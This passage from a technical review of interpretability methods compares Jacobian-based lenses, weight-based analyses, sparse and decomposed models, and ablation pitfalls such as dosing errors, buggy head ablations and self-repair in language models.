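| Output at $x = 2$ (slope × 2) | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Change when $x$ rises to 2.1 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Change when $x$ falls to −2 | −3.52 | −4.36 | −2.00 |

The frozen slope reconstructs the output perfectly, but its prediction for even a small intervention is off by about a fifth. The derivative predicts the effect of the small intervention correctly but can't reconstruct the output, and neither method predicts the effect of the large intervention.

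In fact, reconstructing one output is a very weak test of a matrix. For vectors of length 3,072, as in Llama 3.2 3B, the equation $y = Jx$ imposes 3,072 conditions on about 9.4 million entries. The matrix

$$J = \frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

also satisfies it exactly, and anyone could write it down from the input and output without knowing anything about the model. Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the original input and not in its neighbourhood.

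The frozen Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of one unusual intervention, in which a researcher changes the input vectors while holding every attention weight, rescaling factor and frozen MLP term at its original value. It can therefore describe how the model assembled a particular output from its input. But changing a word in the input also changes the terms that the method froze.

### The Jacobian lens

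Unlike attribution patching, which needs a new backward pass for each text, the J-lens uses the same averaged Jacobian for every text. It is meant to show what an activation disposes the model to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer $\ell$, they computed

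$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

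$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token, and norm is the model's rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies norm and $W_U$ directly to the earlier layer, which is the same as setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix.

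For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used a swap to test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, because the list alone doesn't establish this.

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream associated with one token, called that token's J-lens vector. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the vectors for "spider" and "ant", placed side by side in a matrix $V$. The researchers find the coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ that say how much of each vector the activation contains ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchange the two numbers, and put the result back:

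$$h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If the coordinates were 5 and 1, for example, the swap would subtract $4v_s$ and add $4v_t$. The activation stays the same outside these two directions. Making this change at every token position changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

### What the swaps changed

In a larger test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the J-lens vector for its choice with the vector for an item that was not among its ten most likely answers. This brought the new item into the top five answers in 88% of trials.

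They also obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a "J-space" part and a remainder. The J-space part was the best approximation they could build by adding positive multiples of 16 J-lens vectors, and it held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. With all the changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%.

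This large gap comes partly from how the split was made. The remainder has almost no component along the J-lens vectors used in the approximation, so the averaged Jacobian already predicts that it will hardly affect the scores of the corresponding words. The swaps confirm that this prediction, which comes from infinitesimal changes averaged over other texts, holds for large changes in these prompts. This is good evidence for the lens as a proxy, but weaker evidence that these directions have a special role in the model's computation.

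Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test, because the researchers swap the intermediate concept but look for a change in the answer. In 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept's J-lens vector gave the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8". Their results suggest that the vector did not, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did.

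They repeated the split on 90 questions of this kind, this time allowing 25 J-lens vectors.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five (naming task) | New answer in first place (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder mattered much more in the two-step questions, where its total effect was substantial. The last row shows that most of this effect passed through the J-space in later layers and that the effect by other routes was small.

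In other cases the swaps often failed. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in that language. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence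 that they had inserted into the Spanish.

The lens also missed information that the model was using. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens's number vectors didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer. These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the contrasts were sharp. Words in the lens therefore suggest which interventions to try, but the model may also be using information that the lens doesn't show.

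On questions with an intermediate step, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of two simpler lenses, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found that holding attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians could increase the causal effect of the resulting directions. This fits the results from BERT, although the two studies used very different tests.

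### What an average Jacobian represents

It isn't obvious why an average of derivatives from a thousand texts should be of any use in another one. Suppose that in one context the rest of the model rotates a two-dimensional signal by 60 degrees to the left, and in another by 60 degrees to the right. The average of the two Jacobians is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos 60^\circ & -\sin 60^\circ\\ \sin 60^\circ & \cos 60^\circ\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos 60^\circ & \sin 60^\circ\\ -\sin 60^\circ & \cos 60^\circ\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

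The average Jacobian halves the signal without rotating it, which neither context's Jacobian does. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in four open language models. The average Jacobian had a different pattern of strengths from the individual Jacobians that were averaged.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier explanation, which treats the average Jacobian as an approximation to the best straight-line fit between an activation and the model's later states. The two are equal if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, the function $f(h) = h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but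 the best-fitting line, which passes through both points, has a slope of 1.

Ostrow and colleagues object that the activations of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for the error this causes. They estimated it for one model, Qwen3-8B, and found that it shrinks towards the last layers, which could explain why the lens gives poor readings in early ones. The two groups therefore disagree about how useful the Gaussian case is as a starting point.

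The theory from Ostrow and colleagues, published in October 2026, doesn't need that assumption. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from an activation to the final layer $\tau$ positions later, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. The strength with which the lens $J$ responds to $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect, ignoring its direction:

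$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert.$$

The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the effect survives averaging, first over positions and then over contexts:

$$\rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K(c,\tau)v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K(c,\tau)v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K(c,\tau)v\rVert}.$$

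Multiplying the three factors cancels everything except $\lVert Jv\rVert$, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because it separates the reasons a direction can score high or low. The following example uses three directions whose effect is a single number, measured at the next two positions in each of two contexts.

| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Lens strength |
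|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with position | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with context | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The direction in the last row has the largest effect in both contexts, but the lens doesn't detect it at all. A direction with an effect of 3 in one context out of a hundred, and none in the others, would score only 0.03. The lens is therefore poor at finding influence specific to one text, such as the effect of a word after an instruction to reverse its usual meaning. Researchers need the Jacobian for that text, or an intervention, to find such influence.

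The formula also makes it less surprising that the J-space part of a concept held so little variance. Variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, while the lens measures how much the output responds to a given change. If activations vary by 0.1 along one direction and the output changes ten times as much, the output varies by 1. If they vary by 1 along another direction and the output changes a tenth as much, the output varies by 0.1. The first direction has ten times the effect on the output with about 1% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens picks out can account for any share of the variance.

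In the four open models, the lens's leading directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions on text that the researchers had not used to fit the lens. These effects followed roughly the order the theory predicts. The researchers also trained small transformers to track several hidden quantities, and varied how long each quantity lasted, how fast it changed and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the quantities in the predicted order in almost every case. For the open models, though, the researchers fitted the lens on one dataset and tested only one layer of each model. Their theory also describes the lens matrix as a whole, whereas the swap experiments used the vectors for particular words.

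Even within the texts it averages, the lens doesn't weight all pairs of positions equally. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to one of the next few, and others include one of a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. Building the lens from only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at recovering intermediate concepts.

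### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and at the remaining layer the J-lens was better by only one rank. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which counts more against it because its Jacobian includes effects on later positions. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

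The main result is consistent with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues report in their appendix that the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that predicts the answer "8" from the early layers on will not show the intermediate concept "spider". In their comparison, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts more often than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, although the margin was modest on two.

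The GPT-2 test included no search for intermediate concepts and no swaps, so it provides little evidence about whether J-lens directions predict the results of interventions. It does show that the J-lens poorly predicts what a small model will output next. GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the structure they found in large ones. They have published their code and prompts, so someone could run the swap test on GPT-2 if the questions are easy enough for it to answer.

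## Weights compared with interventions

Researchers can study weights without running the model on any text, which they can't do with attention patterns or Jacobians. They can multiply the weight matrices together to find what a component would do with a given input, but not whether the component ever receives that input.

### What the products describe

Following Elhage and colleagues, a researcher can express a head's $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ in words by multiplying each by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits:

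$$C = W_E\,W_{OV}\,W_U^{\top}, \qquad S = W_E\,W_{QK}\,W_E^{\top}.$$

Each row of $W_E$ is the embedding vector of one token, and $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into logits. The entry of $C$ for "Mary" and "Mary" is the amount the head adds directly to the logit of "Mary" when it attends only to that word. If the largest entries of $C$ lie on the diagonal, the head copies what it attends to. The entry of $S$ for "to" and "Mary" is the pre-softmax score for attending from "to" to "Mary".

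Both tables are exact only for heads in the first layer, and only if we ignore rescaling and word order. The input to later heads also includes what earlier layers have added to each token. An attention weight also depends on the scores of the competing tokens, so a single score doesn't determine it.

Products of weight matrices can also describe connections between heads in different layers. If head A moves a vector $x$ to some position and a later head B attends there, B passes on $x\,W_{OV}^{A}W_{OV}^{B}$. The product $W_{OV}^{A}W_{QK}^{B}$ describes how A's output affects where B attends, and Li and colleagues use its size as their measure of connection.

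### Large products that have no effect

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels. For the query-key matrix, it gives

$$x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k),$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions of length 1 (the singular vectors) and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of channel $k$ (its singular value). A channel adds to the score only if the first token has a component along $u_k$ and the second has one along $v_k$.

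Suppose a head has two channels, with strengths 10 and 0.5. If real tokens have components of 0.1 along the first channel's directions, that channel contributes $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. If they have components of 4 along the second channel's directions, that channel contributes $0.5 \times 4 \times 4 = 8$. The weaker channel contributes 80 times as much, although the overall size of the matrix, 10.01, comes almost entirely from the stronger one.

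*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes two ways weights can go unused on a particular input. The activation may have no component in the directions those weights act on, or the weights may feed a unit that stays inactive.

The usual measure of a matrix's size, the Frobenius norm, treats every input direction as equally common. For inputs $x$ drawn from real text, the average squared size of the output is

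$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert xW\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(W^{\top}M\,W\big), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x^{\top}x].$$

This equals $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ when $M$ is the identity matrix. Otherwise a researcher has to estimate $M$ by running the model on text.

A second problem is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose three features share a two-dimensional space, at 120 degrees to one another, and a unit detects feature A with a weight of 1. Its effective weight from feature B is then $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$, although nothing in the task connects B with the unit. If the unit outputs zero for negative inputs, B alone has no effect, because the output is already zero without it. B changes the output only when A is also present, reducing it from 1 to 0.5.

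Researchers call such accidental connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one prompt at a time. They say that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying single prompts.

### Choosing heads by what they copy

The best recent evidence that a weight-based score can predict the effect of an intervention comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They gave each head two scores based on $W_{OV}$ to find the heads that carry J-lens directions from one token position to another.

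The first measure, gain, is the average size of $v\,W_{OV}$ over the J-lens vectors $v$, divided by the head's gain on random directions. The second measures whether the head preserves which word a vector stands for. For each vector $v_i$, it ranks all the J-lens vectors by how closely they match the direction of the head's output, $v_i W_{OV}$. A head scores 1 for "spider" if the closest match is "spider", and 1/2 if "ant" is closest and "spider" is second. The average of these scores is compared with the same statistic for random directions, so that a head that copies everything would score zero.

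They then ranked the heads on each score, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and selected the top 1% of heads from the layers where the lens gives coherent readings. For comparison, they repeated the search with other sets of directions, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors that preserved the angles between them. None of the sets unrelated to the J-lens produced such a distinctive group of heads.

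Finally, they set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they also zeroed an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that stayed in the top 25 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 before ablation) | 0.09 | No fall |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changed | 5% | 2% |

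In the second test, the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and recorded how often the model reported it. The selected heads were crucial for this kind of report but made little difference to ordinary prediction, as the scores suggested.

The scores depend on text as well as weights, because the J-lens directions come from Jacobians averaged over a thousand texts. The weights then determined which heads copy those directions. The figures of 0.67 and 0.86 come from the layers where ablation had the largest effect. The experiment compared the top 1% of heads, as a group, with random heads, some of which may add little to the residual stream. A stricter control would use heads that add as much but copy other directions. The result also doesn't show that low-scoring heads are unimportant.

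Gurnee and colleagues made a similar measurement for MLP layers. They passed single directions through each layer and found that it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They call this measure approximate because the real gain may depend on what else the activation contains, as with the earlier MLP unit that responded only to two signals together.

### Singular vectors as channels between heads

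A head's matrices can also supply the directions to test. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the weights to find one-dimensional channels through which earlier heads affect later ones. They then replaced a head's output with a scaled singular vector, so that what the head attended to could not affect the result. The replacement still controlled the signal for which name GPT-2 should avoid in the task with Mary and John. Random heads and other components did not have the same effect.

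Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, flipped a model's choice of pronoun by setting its activation along certain singular directions to the average for the opposite gender. They also multiplied the matching singular values by 20. This result shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence of how much they affect it at their normal strength.

Why should singular vectors correspond to anything meaningful? Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, analysed a head trained to attend whenever feature $x$ is present in one token and feature $y$ in the other. They proved that training leaves a single channel, with

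$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the directions of all the features in each token are spread. If they are spread evenly, the singular vectors are exactly the two features. If not, the singular vectors tilt away from them, and someone who has only the weights can't correct for the tilt.

In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the three researchers could not observe the true features, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If channels match features, a few channels should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. One to four channels were typically enough to reach the full preference. This count favors the theory, because it can stop at the largest positive contributions and ignore negative ones that cancel them. But a separate measure of sparsity supports the result. In Pythia, the sparsity disappeared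 when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values unchanged.

The largest contributions often came from channels with the smallest singular values, as in the two-channel example above. This fits poorly with *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which requires large singular values in both the query-key and value-output matrices for information to pass between two tokens. A channel with a small singular value can still matter if the tokens have large enough components along its directions.

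Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a method called ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The method starts from a head that attends strongly from one position to another. It splits the residual stream into the vectors added by each earlier component, then splits each vector along the head's singular directions. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method then removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, which was 2.5 times the uniform attention weight for the task with Mary and John.

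ACC++ needs one run of the model on the prompt but no patching. The fall in attention is not evidence for the method, because the method removes signals until attention falls. As an independent test, removing or boosting the selected signals inside the model changed performance on the names task more than removing or boosting random signals did, even though the activations before and after the intervention had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

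The method also showed that the signals a head responds to can depend on the prompt. One head in GPT-2 helps to copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When that name was the second of the two names, the head responded to a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure, even though its query-key matrix was the same in both cases.

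### Training models with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes forcing weights to zero as a straightforward way to be sure that no interference weights remain.

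The researchers used ablation to find the part of the model responsible for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. They trained a mask to remove as many nodes (neurons and single channels) as possible while keeping task error below a target, and mean-ablated the removed nodes. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead ablated only the circuit and left everything else intact, performance collapsed, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary by this test.

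The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the weights alone don't show which nine the network uses for this task. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace them without data from the task.

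Researchers used their understanding of the bracket circuit to predict a new failure. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. Ablations on the original short prompts would not have revealed it.

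Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. Resample ablation is stricter, and in early experiments Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass. A replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Both papers could be right, since a weight can have a clear meaning even if a pruned circuit leaves out some of the weights the model uses.

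Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, makes it worse at predicting text. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because today's chips work best on dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Researchers have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In preliminary experiments, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type.

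### Dividing an ordinary model's weights into removable parts

Researchers who use parameter decomposition leave the model as it is and divide its weights in a new way. They write each matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where part $c$ responds to the direction $V_c$ and adds to the direction $U_c$. The aim is to find parts such that the model needs only a few of them on any one text. Ablation defines what "needs" means.

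*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to choose the parts that mattered for each input, then tested whether the others could be removed in random combinations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead made random ablations part of the training. The 2026 method from Bushnaq and colleagues adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

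In this latest version, a separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part at each token position, from 0 to 1. The researchers multiply each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and train the decomposition to keep the model's output almost unchanged. A part with importance 1 always stays, while a part with importance 0 may be partly or wholly removed, in any combination with others.

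Allowing any combination of ablations catches errors that a single joint ablation would miss. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both must count as important. The method can also account for the redundant units in $\min(1, A + B)$, because at least one of them has to stay. However, training also penalises unnecessary importance, so it could give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. B's low value would then mean that B can be removed as long as A remains, even though B can still influence the output.

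Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position. The table shows the model's prediction error and how much of its original training it would have needed to reach the same error.

| Parts kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
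|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the rest randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The supposedly unimportant parts therefore still contribute noticeably. The decomposition was also only moderately robust to deliberate attack. After a 20-step search for the most harmful permitted ablation, the output had changed somewhat, but after 160 steps it barely resembled the original. The researchers argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

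The decomposition separates what the weights contribute to attention from what the text contributes. For a query part $q$ and a key part $k$, the contribution to the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(x_i \cdot V_q)\,\big(U_q^{\top}R_{\tau}\,U_k\big)\,(V_k \cdot x_j),$$

where $R_\tau$ is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the positions. The middle factor comes from the weights and the other two depend on the text. Bushnaq and colleagues used a rescaled version of the middle factor to look for pairs that might make heads attend to the preceding token. They needed text for one detail, the usual sign of each part's activation.

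One pair stood out for its strong positive value at short distances in several heads. When the researchers ablated its query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while ablating any other query part in that layer barely changed the average attention. The weights had therefore correctly identified a mechanism that scoring each head separately would have split up.

This was a favourable case because the two parts were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, so whether the outer factors mattered depended little on the text.

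### Where text is still needed

Weights are a good guide to what a component does with a known direction, and to mechanisms that are active almost all the time. They can also help to predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, as with the long lists of brackets. But a researcher has to run the model on text to learn which directions occur, how strongly and in what combinations, which tokens compete for attention, and whether later components compensate for a change.

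Combining the two by averaging over ordinary text, as the matrix $M$ does, can hide rare effects, as it does in the J-lens. Suppose one pathway has a strength of 100 and receives an input of size 1 in one text out of a million, while another has a strength of 1 and receives the same input in every text. Their average squared outputs are 0.01 and 1, so the first pathway ranks below the second, although its effect is 100 times larger when it occurs. The weights alone would rank the first pathway higher, but they could not show whether any text uses it. Ablating the first pathway on ordinary prompts would almost certainly show no effect, and patching in an artificial activation could produce a large effect that no real text would cause.

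## When interventions themselves mislead

The comparisons so far use intervention results as the standard for judging each proxy. An intervention shows how a particular edit changes a particular output on a particular prompt. Researchers usually want to know how much a component contributes when the network runs unedited. These two quantities can differ a lot even when the intervention code works as intended, and sometimes the code has bugs.

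### What the replacement value asks

Zero, mean and resample ablation measure different effects. Zero ablation shows what the model would do if a component added nothing, mean ablation if it added only its average output, and resample ablation if it carried information about some other text.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all three on one scale. Its experiments use pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true, where one statement is true and the other differs from it by a single false detail. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

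$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with its value on the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, and averages 4.5 over a large dataset.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
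|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset average | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 4 |

On both prompts, zero ablation creates a "false" signal four times as strong as the one a false statement produces, rather than removing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is milder, but it can also go wrong when the two activations are close together. If they were 4.1 and 3.9, the same average of 4.5 would be a dose of 5 on the true statement. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the new value.

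### Code that ablates the wrong thing

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. An attention layer in this model joins its heads' outputs into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Ablating one head requires zeroing its slice of this vector before the multiplication. The program instead zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, when every entry already combined the outputs of all the heads.

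Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs of 3 and 1, and the output matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Ablating the first head by setting its output to 0 before applying the matrix gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry of (4, 2) instead gives (0, 2), which is what the layer would add if the heads' outputs were 1 and −1, so this edit changes both heads' contributions without removing either.

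Huang compared the faulty and corrected methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four common words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two methods' estimates of the effects of 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so its output would not have revealed the problem.

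The choice of metric can hide an effect too. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a set of simple sums. Accuracy on the sums couldn't fall any further, so a researcher who used it to check for side effects would find none for any head. Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still rise or fall on both tasks.

With the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and remeasured their effects on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind had an average as large as that of the chosen five.

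The heads therefore matter for copying, but their effect may not be specific to it. Ablating them also hurt performance on the sums, and copying suffered by only 0.139 more. About 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, and this figure rose to 27% in a larger rerun. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could disrupt almost any task. All of these ablations set the head to zero, and Huang did not check whether mean or resample ablation would give the same ranking.

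### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence and found that backup heads copied it instead. McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in 2023 after ablating whole layers of a larger model, and named it the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

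$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

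Some of this repair needs no other component at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

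With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scaling factor that shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. How often the factor shrinks depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

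A November 2026 study accounts for the repair term by term. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the task with Mary and John, and divided up the result as

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the ablated heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, and $H$ is how far the difference actually fell. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name that earlier heads favour, and lower it less when that signal weakens. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to a repair of 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from copy suppression and 0.51 from the other components.

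They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, ablating enough heads in each to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The logit difference rose by about 0.05 in the model with 410 million parameters and fell by 0.38 in the one with 12 billion. Someone who relied on ablation in the smaller model would conclude that its name-retrieving heads do nothing useful.

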